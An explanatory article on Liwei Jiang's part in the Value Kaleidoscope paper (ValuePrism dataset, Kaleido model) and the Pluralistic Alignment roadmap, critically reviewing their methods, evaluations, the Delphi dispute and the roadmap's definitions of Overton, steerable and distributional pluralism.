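# Liwei Jiang's work on Value Kaleidoscope and "A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment"

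## Liwei Jiang's part in the two papers and the problem they address

Liwei Jiang is a computer scientist who works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. She co-authored two papers on the difficulty that people's values differ and a single person's values can conflict. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduces ValuePrism, a dataset of the values, rights and duties that bear on everyday situations, and Kaleido, a model that lists and weighs them. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) sets out definitions and tests for pluralistic alignment, which means designing AI systems to serve people with differing values and perspectives rather than one average preference. Taylor Sorensen, a fellow doctoral student at the University of Washington, led both papers.

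Jiang studied computer science and mathematics at Colby College and began a doctorate at the University of Washington in 2019 under Yejin Choi, a specialist in natural language processing and the last author on both papers. From 2020 to 2024 Jiang was also a student researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. She joined the chipmaker NVIDIA as a student researcher in March 2025, became a research scientist there in April 2026, and defended her doctorate a month later. In January 2026 the funder Schmidt Sciences granted her 100,000 hours of computing time for research on pluralistic alignment, and she is a co-organiser of the Pluralistic Alignment workshop at ICML 2026, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

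### How averaging hides a conflict

A chatbot starts as a pretrained model, which has learned only to predict text. Developers then post-train it to follow instructions and behave as they want. A common form of post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such picks to predict how well raters would like any answer, and gives the answer a score. The developers then adjust the chatbot until its answers score higher.

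The problem is that there are many raters, but each answer gets only one score. In the roadmap, Sorensen and colleagues point out that RLHF rests on the unstated assumption that a model should fit the "average" human preference, and so treats disagreement between raters as noise.

Jiang had illustrated the problem a few months earlier in a joint talk with Zeerak Talat, a researcher who had criticised her previous work. In the slides for the talk, *On the Outcomes of Scientific Disagreements on Machine Morality* (Jiang and Talat, 2023), two people judge the act of telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings. One calls it bad because you should always be honest, and the other calls it good because it helps a friend. If "good" counts as +1 and "bad" as −1, the average is 0, or "neutral". The same two people then judge wearing a blue shirt, and since neither cares, both answer 0 and the average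 is again 0. A system that keeps only the average loses the spread of the verdicts, so it cannot tell a moral conflict from a matter of indifference.

The example is simplified, since RLHF raters usually compare answers instead of grading actions, but the same thing happens with comparisons. A standard reward model converts the gap between two answers' scores into a predicted chance that a rater will pick one over the other. If half the raters firmly want answer A and half firmly want answer B, the best-fitting gap is zero. It is also zero if nobody has a preference and everyone picks at random.

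Some of the variation disappears even before post-training starts. In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, the dissertation that brings the two papers together with later work, Sorensen (2025) notes that most researchers who build language datasets try to minimise disagreement among their raters. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of AI decisions in different organisations, extends the complaint about RLHF from individuals to institutions. Developers often train on pooled preferences, so a model may encode a consensus set of values where organisations differ. This is an inference from how RLHF works, and how much the averaging changes a finished chatbot's answers is a separate, empirical question.

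### What value pluralism claims

Jiang's slides present the lie as a case for value pluralism, the view that there are several genuine values which cannot all be reduced to one and may conflict. The opposite view, monism, holds that all value reduces to a single thing. A monist who thinks that only happiness matters would value honesty and friendship only so far as they make people happier, so the right choice about the lie is whichever produces more happiness, even if that is hard to work out. A pluralist thinks that honesty and friendship each count in their own right, so either choice may mean giving up something that matters.

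*Value Kaleidoscope* distinguishes this view from two others that are easily confused with it. Relativism holds that no moral system is more correct than another. A pluralist can disagree and say that honesty and friendship really are valuable and that cruelty is not. Political pluralism is the view about societies that diversity is good for democracy and that power should be spread among different groups. A monist could accept that, for instance by arguing that such societies are happier. Sorensen and colleagues decline to take "a hard stance" on which of these positions is right. They want to model the values people bring to decisions, and they think this is worth doing either way.

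One of their co-authors, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas, had already argued against current practice on philosophical grounds. He objected to what he called preference-based utilitarianism, the idea that the best act is the one likely to satisfy human preferences most fully. Jiang applies that label directly to RLHF in the slides. On this reading, RLHF is monist because it treats preference satisfaction as the only value. Sorensen also writes in the dissertation that common practice in the field reflects an assumption of value monism.

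That seems stronger than the argument needs. A developer can average ratings for convenience, without holding any theory of value. Nor does disagreement among raters show that pluralism is true, since two people who both care only about happiness may still disagree about the lie because they expect different consequences from it. Everyone might also agree that the lie is acceptable while each still sees honesty as a reason against it. Conflict between values and disagreement between people are therefore separate problems, and the slide shows them together because each of its two people voices exactly one value. *Value Kaleidoscope* deals mostly with conflict between values in a given situation, while the roadmap deals more with differences between people. The practical objection that averaging discards information someone may need applies to both problems, and a monist can accept it.

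### Delphi and its critics

Before either paper, Jiang led the work on Delphi, a system open to the same objection. Delphi, which appeared in October 2021, took a short description of an action and returned a single moral verdict, such as "it's rude" or "it's okay", without listing the values on either side. It was trained on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments by ordinary people. Jiang is the first author of the version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025).

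Talat and several co-authors released a critical response within weeks, which became *A word on machine ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022). They object that the Norm Bank includes non-moral judgments, and that using it implies that moral judgments can be derived from short snippets of text with little context. They also object to the project's aim. Jiang's team had described Delphi as a model of descriptive ethics, meaning what people judge to be right or wrong. Talat and colleagues reply that any model built for this task will end up as an inconsistent model of normative ethics, meaning what people ought to do. This objection is understandable, because the answer "it's wrong" is a moral verdict whatever the model's makers intended, and verdicts pooled from people with different principles may be inconsistent.

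Jiang and Talat revisited the dispute in their joint talk on 7 December 2023, at a workshop of the EMNLP language-technology conference in Singapore. Each had about 22 minutes, followed by a short discussion of how they had resolved the conflict and how researchers should communicate disagreement. According to the timeline in Talat's half, a friend asked about Delphi at around 3 a.m. on 16 October 2021, and Talat tweeted about it within the hour. The co-authors first spoke around 20 October, considered dropping the response, and released a draft on 7 November. Under "Outcomes", Talat listed "a lot of hurt feelings" and perhaps too much discussion online.

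Jiang called her half "Delphi, and My Sparked Research Journey". In it she presented Kaleido, then under review, as one of seven follow-ups by her and her collaborators, and spent more slides on it than on any of the others. She listed among Kaleido's limitations that it is not meant for giving advice and that its goal is "not to output judgment", which reads like a lesson from the Delphi affair. Talat's half also has a slide with the title of *Value Kaleidoscope*, but no written comment on it. The next two slides show a person distorted by mirrors and Boris Karloff as Frankenstein's monster. Both speakers evidently saw Kaleido as part of what followed the dispute, but it is unclear whether Talat thought it met the objections.

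Judging by the paper itself, *Value Kaleidoscope* meets some of these objections. Kaleido gives a set of considerations and indicates which way each one weighs, whereas Delphi gave a single verdict. Sorensen and colleagues also automatically filtered out situations unrelated to morality, and they cite Talat and colleagues to support their complaint that AI systems wash out variation. But the objection about context still applies, because ValuePrism's 31,000 situations are also short snippets, selected from 1.3 million that members of the public had typed into the Delphi demonstration website.

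### What the record shows about authorship

Jiang is the second of 13 authors on *Value Kaleidoscope* and the eighth of 12 on the roadmap. Sorensen is first on both, and both papers list Sorensen and Choi as contacts. In computer science, the first author has usually done the largest share of the work and the last has supervised it. Positions in between are much weaker evidence of who did what, although second of 13 suggests a larger part than eighth of 12. Jiang's publication list uses symbols to mark equal contributions on other papers, but not on these two.

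Jiang's individual contribution to either paper cannot be isolated from the papers themselves or from Sorensen's dissertation. The roadmap has no statement of who did what. *Value Kaleidoscope* doesn't divide up the work in its main text or acknowledgments, and its datasheet, a standard form that documents how a dataset came about, credits the data collection to the paper's authors without naming individuals. Universities expect candidates to show which work in a dissertation is their own, but in section 1.3 Sorensen describes both papers only as "jointly-authored". The dissertation's abstract uses the first person singular for the framework, the dataset and the model, but that is the convention for such abstracts, and the chapters mostly say "we". Its acknowledgments thank Jiang as one of several colleagues in "multiple fruitful collaborations".

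Seven of the 13 people who wrote *Value Kaleidoscope*, including Sorensen, also co-wrote the published Delphi paper, and the situations in its dataset, ValuePrism, came from Delphi's users. Jiang is one of only five people who worked on both *Value Kaleidoscope* and the roadmap.

Jiang describes her part in *Humanistic, Pluralistic, and Coevolutionary AI Safety and Alignment*, a research statement from her 2025–26 search for an academic post. She writes "I developed Delphi" but "my colleagues and I developed Kaleido". Applicants have every reason to claim as much credit as they fairly can in such a document, so the shared credit for Kaleido is probably accurate. She adds that Kaleido "catalyzed" the roadmap. The dates fit, since *Value Kaleidoscope* appeared in September 2023 and the roadmap in February 2024. The roadmap also cites *Value Kaleidoscope* several times, once as a possible source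 of data for measuring pluralism. Sorensen's dissertation reverses the order, but only for presentation, with the roadmap as the theory and Kaleido as a partial execution of it.

The statement's claims about influence need more caution. Jiang credits Kaleido with "introducing value pluralism to the AI community" and calls the roadmap "the seminal work in this field". She also reports that the roadmap inspired a workshop at the NeurIPS conference in 2024 and that the website PaperDigest ranked it 22nd among the most influential AI papers of its year on one preprint server. The claim about introducing value pluralism is too strong. Sorensen acknowledges that others were already working on pluralism and AI, and credits the group with a set of definitions, a research agenda and the term "pluralistic alignment". Other papers provide independent evidence of the roadmap's influence. *Reflections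 and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) takes its definition of pluralistic alignment from Sorensen and colleagues, and *Whose Alignment?* uses the roadmap's categories to classify its own proposal.

Jiang's more recent position goes beyond both papers. In April 2026 she spoke at the University of Illinois, using the same abstract as for her talk at UMass CICS's *NLP Seminar*. In that abstract, published in Illinois ECE's *Liwei Jiang, Electrical and Computer Engineering Department Seminar* (2026), she argues that alignment "cannot remain static" because people and AI systems both change, and that it has to become a continuing process in which each adapts to the other. If she is right, a fixed record of human values such as ValuePrism will go out of date. GPT-4 generated ValuePrism's values, rights and duties between May and July 2023, and according to the datasheet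 no updates are planned.

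## ValuePrism and Kaleido: modelling the values that compete in one situation

In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen and colleagues sort the considerations that bear on a decision into values, rights and duties. Values are goods or ideals that people pursue for their own sake, such as happiness or freedom. Rights are claims a person has against others or society, either to receive something, such as education, or to be left unharmed. Duties are moral obligations to others or society, and they give people a reason to act whether or not they want to. These types overlap; safety, for example, can be both a value and a right.

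### How GPT-4 wrote the dataset

Sorensen and colleagues cut the 1.3 million Delphi queries down to 31,000 situations. They used Flan-T5, a small open language model, to discard entries that were off-topic or did not describe an action, and removed questions by keyword search. Much of what remained was toxic or sexually explicit, so they drew 95% of the final set from the milder entries. The situations still reflect what people liked to try on Delphi. When the team grouped similar situations, the largest cluster by far had 732 variations on stealing bread to relieve hunger.

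The team then gave each situation to GPT-4, at the time OpenAI's most capable model, along with definitions of values, rights and duties. They asked it to list every consideration that people might find relevant, including ones that conflict. GPT-4 explained each item in one to three sentences and labelled its valence, meaning whether it supports the action, opposes it or could do either. For the situation "Going 50 mph over the speed limit to get my wife to a ...", GPT-4 listed the wife's well-being and her right to healthcare as supporting the action, and safety and the duty to obey the law as opposing it. The run cost $1,043.80 and produced about 98,000 values, 49,000 rights and 72,000 duties, roughly seven items per situation.

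Sorensen and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate the values in ValuePrism because they found that listing everything relevant to a situation was hard work, and paying crowdworkers to do it for 31,000 situations would have cost too much. Their impression, which they did not measure, was that their own lists were more accurate than GPT-4's but that GPT-4's were often broader. ValuePrism therefore records GPT-4's predictions of what people care about. According to the datasheet, one purpose of the project was to discover which values a large language model already contains.

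### What Kaleido learns to do

Kaleido is a much smaller model that Sorensen and colleagues trained on this data. The standard version has 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and the others range from 60 million to 11 billion. It learns four tasks, which the lie to protect a friend's feelings can illustrate:

- **Generation:** given the situation, name a value, right or duty that bears on it, such as honesty.
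- **Relevance:** given the situation and an item, decide whether the item matters. Honesty does, but economic well-being does not.
- **Valence:** decide whether the item supports the action, opposes it or could do either. Honesty opposes the lie.
- **Explanation:** write a sentence connecting the two, for instance that someone who values honesty may prefer to tell the truth even if it hurts.

Kaleido gives probabilities for relevance and valence instead of bare labels. In an example that Sorensen and colleagues published with their code, the situation is biking to work instead of driving. Kaleido gives convenience a relevance of 0.98, with a 75% chance that it opposes biking and a 22% chance that it could go either way.

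For the relevance score, the team counted an item as relevant to a situation if GPT-4 had written it for that situation, and as irrelevant if they had taken it from another. GPT-4 never graded relevance, so the score estimates whether GPT-4 would have mentioned a consideration, not how much the consideration should count.

Both scores change with the wording. For "Leticia kisses Marco", consent could support or oppose the action. If the user adds that Marco doesn't agree, consent opposes it, and if the user adds that he is sick, health becomes relevant. This partly answers the objection that Delphi judged actions with too little context, although Kaleido still has no way to get details that the user leaves out.

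To produce a full list, the Kaleido system first generates 100 candidates and ranks them by relevance. It drops those below a threshold, then any that closely resemble an item it has already kept. On average, about eight items remain. The slides by Jiang and Talat illustrate these steps with the biking example. The system drops non-discrimination because it scores only 0.04 for relevance. It also drops "contribute to a cleaner environment", which is highly relevant but nearly repeats "be environmentally responsible".

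### From a list of values to a verdict

Sorensen and colleagues built Kaleido to lay out considerations, but they also show how to combine its scores into a judgment of an action *a*:

V(a) = Σ R(v|a) × V(v|a)

The formula sums over every value, right and duty *v* on the list. R(v|a) is the item's relevance, and V(v|a) is its valence, given as three probabilities, for "supports", "opposes" and "either". The result is three totals, and dividing each by their sum turns them into shares.

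The lie and the blue shirt from Jiang's slides can illustrate the calculation, with numbers invented for the purpose. For the lie, suppose that honesty and the friend's well-being each have a relevance of 0.9, and that honesty certainly opposes the lie while well-being certainly supports it. Each side totals 0.9, so each gets half the share. Entropy measures how evenly the shares are spread, and here it is −(0.5 × log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.5) = 1 bit. For the blue shirt, suppose the only item is personal taste, which could go either way. "Either" then takes the whole share, so the entropy is zero.

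| Case (invented numbers) | Supports | Opposes | Either | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie, both values counted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Lie, honesty's weight set to zero | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lie, friend's well-being set to zero | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wearing a blue shirt | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

This method distinguishes the two cases, which a simple average does not. It also lets a user ignore any value by giving it a weight of zero. Dropping honesty turns the tie into full support for the lie, and dropping the friend's well-being turns it into full opposition.

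As an account of moral weighing, though, the formula has problems. It weights each item by relevance, which only estimates whether GPT-4 would mention it. It can also count one concern several times, because the system removes duplicates only within each type. One of the ten randomly chosen outputs in the paper's appendix is for "Driving at the maximum speed of the road", and six of its eight items oppose the action. They include both safety and the right to safety, as well as rule-following, law-abiding behavior and the duty to follow traffic laws. Driving at the speed limit is legal, so the last three look like mistakes as well as repeats. Finally, adding everything up on one scale fits awkwardly with value pluralism. A pluralist can still weigh honesty against friendship, but would want some reason for how much each counts relative to the other.

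Kaleido also matched people's recorded moral judgments less often than Delphi did on all four datasets the team tried. Delphi had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on that kind of data.

The formula's more interesting use is predicting when people will find a case difficult. The team computed the entropy for 1,367 scenarios from MoralChoice, a dataset that labels about half of its moral scenarios as highly ambiguous. They also computed it for social norms from SocialChem, comparing those that crowdworkers thought at least 99% of people would agree with and those they thought fewer than half would. Entropy tended to be higher for the ambiguous scenarios and the controversial norms, although the team hadn't trained Kaleido to predict ambiguity or controversy. In the dissertation, Sorensen reports that a simple entropy cut-off correctly classified 81% of the MoralChoice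 scenarios and 70% of the SocialChem norms.

These results are encouraging, but the SocialChem labels are guesses about how far people agree, not counts of actual disagreement. The team also chose a separate cut-off for each dataset to get the best score, so accuracy on new cases would probably be lower. The cut-offs are 0.42 and 0.74 nats. The evenly split lie has an entropy of 1 bit, or about 0.69 nats, so it would count as ambiguous under the first cut-off and uncontroversial under the second. Entropy seems useful for ranking cases within a dataset, but no single level of entropy indicates a moral conflict across datasets.

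### How people rated the values

Sorensen and colleagues asked three crowdworkers to judge each item in a tenth of ValuePrism. All three approved 91% of the items and 87% of the valence labels. The question was deliberately lenient, since annotators could approve an item they disagreed with if they thought someone could reasonably hold it.

The annotators also agreed little about which items were bad. Individually they approved 97% of items, and all three approved 91%. If each had rejected 3% at random, all three would still have approved 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97, or 91%, of them. The paper's measure of agreement beyond chance is close to zero, at 0.04, though Sorensen and colleagues point out that such low values are common when nearly all answers are the same. The check is decent evidence that most items are acceptable, but it does little to identify the ones that aren't.

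A second test compared Kaleido's lists with GPT-4's on 200 new situations. For each situation, two annotators saw both lists, without explanations or valences, and chose which was better overall, which was more complete and which was more accurate. The table shows how often each version won, where 50% is a draw. GPT-4 listed 7.0 items on average.

| Kaleido version | Items listed | Overall | Coverage | Accuracy |
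|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11B | 8.3 | 58.3% | 71.1% | 62.5% |
| 3B | 8.2 | 55.5% | 65.1% | 58.9% |
| 3B, "verbose" | 11.1 | 58.0% | 86.1% | 69.0% |
| 3B, no relevance filter | 11.2 | 51.9% | 81.4% | 64.3% |
| 3B, "concise" | 5.0 | 39.0% | 27.4% | 32.4% |

Kaleido surprisingly outperforms its teacher model. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that it benefits from specialising and from using its relevance score to discard its own weak suggestions. Length probably explains part of the result too. Adjusting the 3B system to list more items raised its overall score from 55.5% to 58.0%, while the concise version's score fell to 39.0%. With about 400 judgments per version, the increase could be chance, but the fall could not. More surprisingly, annotators rated the verbose lists as more accurate, although the extra items are presumably ones that the normal settings would reject. Longer lists may simply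 make a better impression.

However, length doesn't fully explain the results. Without the relevance filter, the 3B system's lists were as long as the verbose ones but won only 51.9% of the time. Kaleido's advantage over GPT-4 looks real but modest, and annotators often disagreed about it. Two people judging the same pair of lists gave the same overall answer 57% of the time.

The relevance scores fared worse. The team collected 18 human judgments on each of about 700 items and compared the share of people who called an item relevant with Kaleido's score. The correlations were between 0.25 and 0.31, and the largest model had the lowest. Even the highest accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in people's answers. In fairness, GPT-4 had written all of these items for the situations in question, so most were relevant and there was little variation to predict. But Kaleido's verdicts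 still deserve less trust than its lists, because the decision formula uses the relevance scores as weights.

### Whose values does ValuePrism contain?

To find out whether the dataset favours some groups, Sorensen and colleagues recruited 613 people in the United States, with an effort to include marginalised groups. Participants saw items from 100 situations and said whether they personally agreed with each one and whether any perspective was missing. On average, they agreed with 81% of the items. The team compared groups by age, gender, race, politics, sexual orientation, religion, religiosity and education, and found no significant differences after correcting for the number of tests. Liberals agreed with 83% of items and conservatives with 80%.

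Jiang presented this result in her 2023 talk, but she also showed that "groups differed on a few values". According to her slide, liberals were 78% more likely than conservatives to agree that redistributing rich people's land to the poor may lead to more efficient land use. Eleven of 14 liberals agreed and none of three conservatives did, so the figure is a gap in percentage points. Conservatives were more likely to agree that giving people things for free may undermine personal responsibility, with eight of nine agreeing compared with four of 16 liberals.

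Those samples are too small to establish much, especially since the team picked out the widest gaps among 683 items. The evidence is somewhat stronger for an item about helping a fugitive in Pennsylvania in 1851, when federal law required the return of escaped slaves. Sixteen of 17 liberals agreed that a duty to protect life extends to feeding and sheltering the fugitive, compared with seven of 17 conservatives. Even a gap that wide could occur by chance once or twice among 683 items.

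Still, the examples show why similar averages don't make a dataset representative. If liberals accept one item and reject another, and conservatives do the reverse, both groups accept half of the items and the overall comparison shows no difference. The study could also easily have missed real differences in small groups, because its demographic tables cover only 468 people, among them seven Jews, three Hindus and two Muslims.

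Comparing people by race or religion may miss some of their disagreements about ValuePrism's items. In later work, Sorensen grouped people by values inferred from their past judgments, and these groups predicted people's ratings far better than the same number of demographic groups did.

A more basic problem is that agreement with a list doesn't show whether the list is complete. A religious participant could accept all seven items for a situation even though the one that matters most to them is missing. The paper offers some reassurance by reporting that the crowdworkers who checked the dataset added missing items only 0.35% of the time when given the chance. But to add an item, they had to tick a box and write something at the end of a task that mostly involved grading existing items. Sorensen and colleagues had themselves decided against having crowdworkers write the dataset partly because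 thinking up values takes so much effort.

When asked directly whether a perspective was missing, the 613 participants said yes 30% of the time. That figure is probably too high, since many people wrote only "Yes" or made comments that didn't fit the framework, such as "do what is correct". The true omission rate is unknown, but the 0.35% figure is best read as a measure of how rarely busy workers volunteer extra text.

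The team's comparison with an outside list is more convincing. They extracted 41 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found a match in ValuePrism for all but one, the protection of privacy, home and reputation. That exception is doubtful, because a "right to privacy" appears among the dataset's published examples. However, the check covers only rights, and GPT-4 would know such a famous document well.

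### The authors' replies and later reuse

Sorensen and colleagues concede much of this. They warn that GPT-4 may have introduced "the majority's bias", and state in the datasheet that they neither claim nor believe that ValuePrism is a comprehensive set of representative human values. Jiang adds in her slides that the English-only data probably fits the values of English-speaking countries better. The team mainly replies that they tested for bias as far as they could, that other researchers can inspect the data and models, and that nobody should use either for advice or real decisions. This is a reasonable defence of a research dataset, but it would not justify using Kaleido to decide which values a deployed system should respect.

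They gave a more specific answer to the worry about false balance, which is that a system built to find competing values will invent a case for something indefensible. They wrote 20 extreme situations, ten bad ones such as genocide and ten good ones such as making a friend smile. Kaleido produced nothing in favour of the bad actions and nothing against the good ones. Value Kaleidoscope calls this "limited evidence", which seems right, because contrived reasons are more likely in less clear-cut cases. One of the ten random outputs in the appendix lists compassion and gratitude in support of "High-fiving someone because their dog passed away".

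Other researchers have reused ValuePrism, but independent retests are much harder to find. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) builds a training set from it to teach models to present several perspectives in one answer. The paper wrongly describes ValuePrism as 218,000 situations with perspectives "each assessed by human annotators". The dataset has 31,000 situations, and people checked about a tenth of them. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) uses the dataset's rights and duties as examples of subjective judgment. GPT-4o-mini sorted them into ten categories from Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, and psychologists agreed with 95% of a sample of 3,000. That agreement supports the sorting but does not test whether GPT-4 chose the right considerations. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) cites the finding that people preferred Kaleido's lists to GPT-4's. The VALUEPRISM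 in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) is an unrelated medical benchmark of 50 clinical dilemmas that physicians reviewed.

*VISPA* (2026) picks its values from existing theories and traditions instead of having a model write them, to counter bias and under-representation in earlier work. Its list has 31 entries, including Ubuntu, Confucianism, karma and face, and each has a known source. ValuePrism has about 4,200 distinct values and can match them closely to a particular situation, but when a value is missing, nobody can tell whether GPT-4 classed it as irrelevant or never evaluated it.

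## The roadmap's three kinds of pluralistic model and three kinds of benchmark

ValuePrism lists the considerations that bear on one decision, but a chatbot also has to answer people who weigh those considerations differently. In the roadmap, Sorensen and colleagues define three ways for a model to do this. To see how they differ, suppose a town asks its adult residents whether schools should ban mobile phones, and 60% say yes, 30% say no, and 10% say it depends on the pupils' age.

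### Three ways to answer the same question

Overton pluralism means presenting all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, a political term for the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. A model of this kind would explain the case for a ban, the case against it and the case for deciding by age. It would include both the 10% view and the 60% view, regardless of their shares.

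Under steerable pluralism, a model answers faithfully from whichever value or perspective it is asked to reflect. It would probably argue against a ban if a user told it to put children's independence first, and for one if told to put concentration in class first.

A model is distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 100 people separately asked such a model the phone question, each would see only one answer, with about 60 getting a yes, 30 a no and 10 an "it depends".

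The three kinds of model suit different uses. Sorensen and colleagues recommend Overton pluralism for advice, because chatbots often give confident but inconsistent advice that sways people's judgment. Overton pluralism needs room for a long answer. Steerable pluralism helps with customisation, for example in writing assistants or mental-health tools built around therapeutic values. Distributional pluralism is useful when a model stands in for a population, such as when researchers test a survey before paying people to take it. It would be a poor choice for customer support, where a company wants to control what the model says.

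Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that one model may not be able to satisfy all three definitions. A model that always gives the three-part answer never gives the plain yes that 60% of residents give, and a model that copies the residents leaves out two of the three views every time. A system that can switch between modes would avoid much of this conflict, since a user could ask for either all the views or a simulated resident. Someone would still have to choose the default for when the user doesn't specify.

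*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* used a benchmark of 50 medical dilemmas to compare 25 physicians with 12 language models, asking each model ten times per case. The models often acknowledged values on both sides. But 11 of the 12 gave the same recommendation all ten times in at least half the cases, and the models' consistency was almost unrelated to how divided the physicians were. The models therefore showed some Overton pluralism in what they discussed but very little distributional pluralism in what they recommended.

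This is not obviously a fault, since few patients would want their treatment to depend on a random draw. But a single model that advises many patients would apply its own priorities to all of them, which is the paper's main concern.

### Which answers count as reasonable?

The definition of Overton pluralism depends on the word "reasonable". Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it, so a popular falsehood seems to qualify. Many people believe that humans use only 10% of their brains, so a model might have to present this as one reasonable view among several. The definition of a correct answer has the same weakness. An answer is correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority agree with it, so a mistake that nearly everyone shares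 would count as correct.

In fairness, "A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment" introduces reasonable answers for questions with no established correct answer, and the question about brains has one. But the formal definition doesn't include this restriction.

The roadmap also offers two remedies. The first is to allow top-down restrictions, such as safety rules, that exclude an answer however popular it is. This would work, but whoever writes the rules would decide what to exclude. The second is to state the support or certainty for each answer, which the roadmap acknowledges was hard for the language models of the time. This would reduce false balance, where a weak position seems equal to a strong one. But support and certainty are different. A model that reported only how many people believe the brain myth might make it more credible, so it would also need to give the evidence.

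The definition also doesn't specify how large a "significant swath" is. Sorensen and colleagues suggest polling people and setting a minimum level of support. With a 5% minimum, all three answers about phones are reasonable, but a 15% minimum would exclude "it depends". *Towards Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs* (Shetty, Naseem and colleagues, 2026), a survey organised around the roadmap's definitions, describes reasonable answers as ones "the majority of the population would agree upon". Taken literally, that would reduce Overton pluralism to majority rule, because only the yes would count as reasonable.

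In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) turned the definition of Overton pluralism into a measurement. Sorensen is a co-author, so the paper is not fully independent of the roadmap. The team recruited 1,208 people in the United States and gave each three of 60 contested questions. Participants wrote down their own view, voted on other people's statements and rated how well answers from eight language models represented them. The team grouped participants by their votes and treated each group as a viewpoint. A model covered a viewpoint if the group rated its answer at least 4 out of 5 on average.

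A model's score is the share of viewpoints it covers. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six viewpoints on a question about gun control. An answer that reflected only two of them, held by 61% and 5% of participants, would score 2/6, or 0.33. The researchers also calculate a version weighted by popularity, in which the same answer would score about 0.66. The weighted version penalizes a model less for omitting a rare view, but it also weakens the distinction between Overton pluralism and following the majority.

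The eight models, all from 2024 or 2025, scored between 0.35 and 0.41. Even counting a viewpoint as covered when any one of the eight covered it raised the score to only 0.69. The scores are low partly because a model can describe a view and still fail if the people who hold it feel poorly represented. The team also chose questions that facts alone can't settle, so the benchmark shows that researchers can apply the definition to contested values, but it doesn't test what happens when a popular view is factually wrong.

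*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compares models' answers with the claims people make in real discussions. It reports that models cover fewer of those claims once the user reveals a belief.

### Copying a population's answers

Distributional pluralism has a more direct problem with bad answers. If a tenth of a population holds a hateful view, a model that matches the population will express it a tenth of the time. Sorensen and colleagues suggest first limiting the model to reasonable answers. Suppose the 10% in the phone survey had given a hateful answer instead of "it depends". Removing it and rescaling the rest would leave 67% yes and 33% no. The model would be safer, but it would no longer match the town's views.

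Someone also has to choose which population the model should match. The 60% figure describes the town's adults, and its pupils might well say no. The choice is even harder for a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, and the roadmap leaves open whom such a chatbot should match. For many open-ended questions, nobody has data on how often people give each answer.

Matching the total can also hide large errors about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example with two groups of equal size. In the first group 80% of people choose option A, and in the second 20% do, so the overall share is 50%. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second also produces 50% overall.

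### Steering by group and the risk of stereotypes

Under steerable pluralism, someone must decide which perspectives a model may adopt. Sorensen and colleagues would rule some out, such as hate speech, and admit that the choice could be as subjective as deciding what is reasonable. They also warn that steering by broad attributes can stereotype people.

Wu and Bodhwani make this risk measurable by separating movement (how much a model's answers change when a user mentions a group) from fidelity (how closely those answers match the group's views). Suppose that 40% of the town's teenagers favour a phone ban, 50% oppose it and 10% say it depends. By default, the model gives the adults' 60/30/10 split, so 20% of its answers would have to change to match the teenagers. If a user then asks it to answer as a teenager and it says no 95% of the time and yes 5% of the time, 45% of its answers would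 have to change, so its strong response to the label has made it less accurate.

Jiang led a related study of how much a group label reveals about an individual. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2025) argue that fixed demographic categories can hide individual differences or even encourage stereotyping. They took about 93,000 people's answers to the World Values Survey, a large international questionnaire, and turned them into statements of each person's values. They then gave a language model some information about a person and had it predict 39 answers they had held back. The table shows how well OpenAI's GPT-4o did.

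| Information about the person | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 54.8% |
| Demographics only | 60.3% |
| 50 value statements | 60.6% |
| 200 value statements | 63.5% |

Adding demographics improved the predictions by 5.5 percentage points, but about 40% were still wrong. Jiang and colleagues conclude that demographic information alone can't precisely describe someone's values. That seems right as a warning against treating a demographic label as a person's opinion.

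However, fifty statements about someone's values were barely more useful to GPT-4o than demographics, and demographics were more useful when it had to predict finer-grained answers. Always predicting the majority's answer was correct about 65% of the time, which is better than GPT-4o did with 200 statements. The results may therefore reflect GPT-4o's difficulty in using personal information more than how much a better predictor could learn from demographics. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on predicting ratings from inferred values, is stronger evidence for Jiang's view.

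The study also doesn't entirely rule out steering by group. A model could accurately describe how teenagers' views are split even if it couldn't predict what any one teenager thinks. It would be a mistake, though, to present the most common answer as the view of all teenagers.

### Three kinds of benchmark

Most benchmarks for testing models have a single objective, and in the roadmap Sorensen and colleagues call these monistic. A pluralistic benchmark has several objectives and measures each one separately.

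The simplest kind is a multi-objective benchmark, which reports all the scores instead of merging them. Suppose model A scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.6 for harmlessness, model B scores 0.6 and 0.8, and model C scores 0.5 on both. C drops out because A is better on both. A and B tie for first because each is better on one objective. A developer who needs one winner can still combine the scores, but has to specify how. If harmlessness gets 70% of the weight, B wins by 0.74 to 0.66, and if helpfulness gets 70%, A wins by the same margin. The drawback is that more models tie for first as objectives are added, because fewer models beat another on all of them. The result also depends on the choice of objectives.

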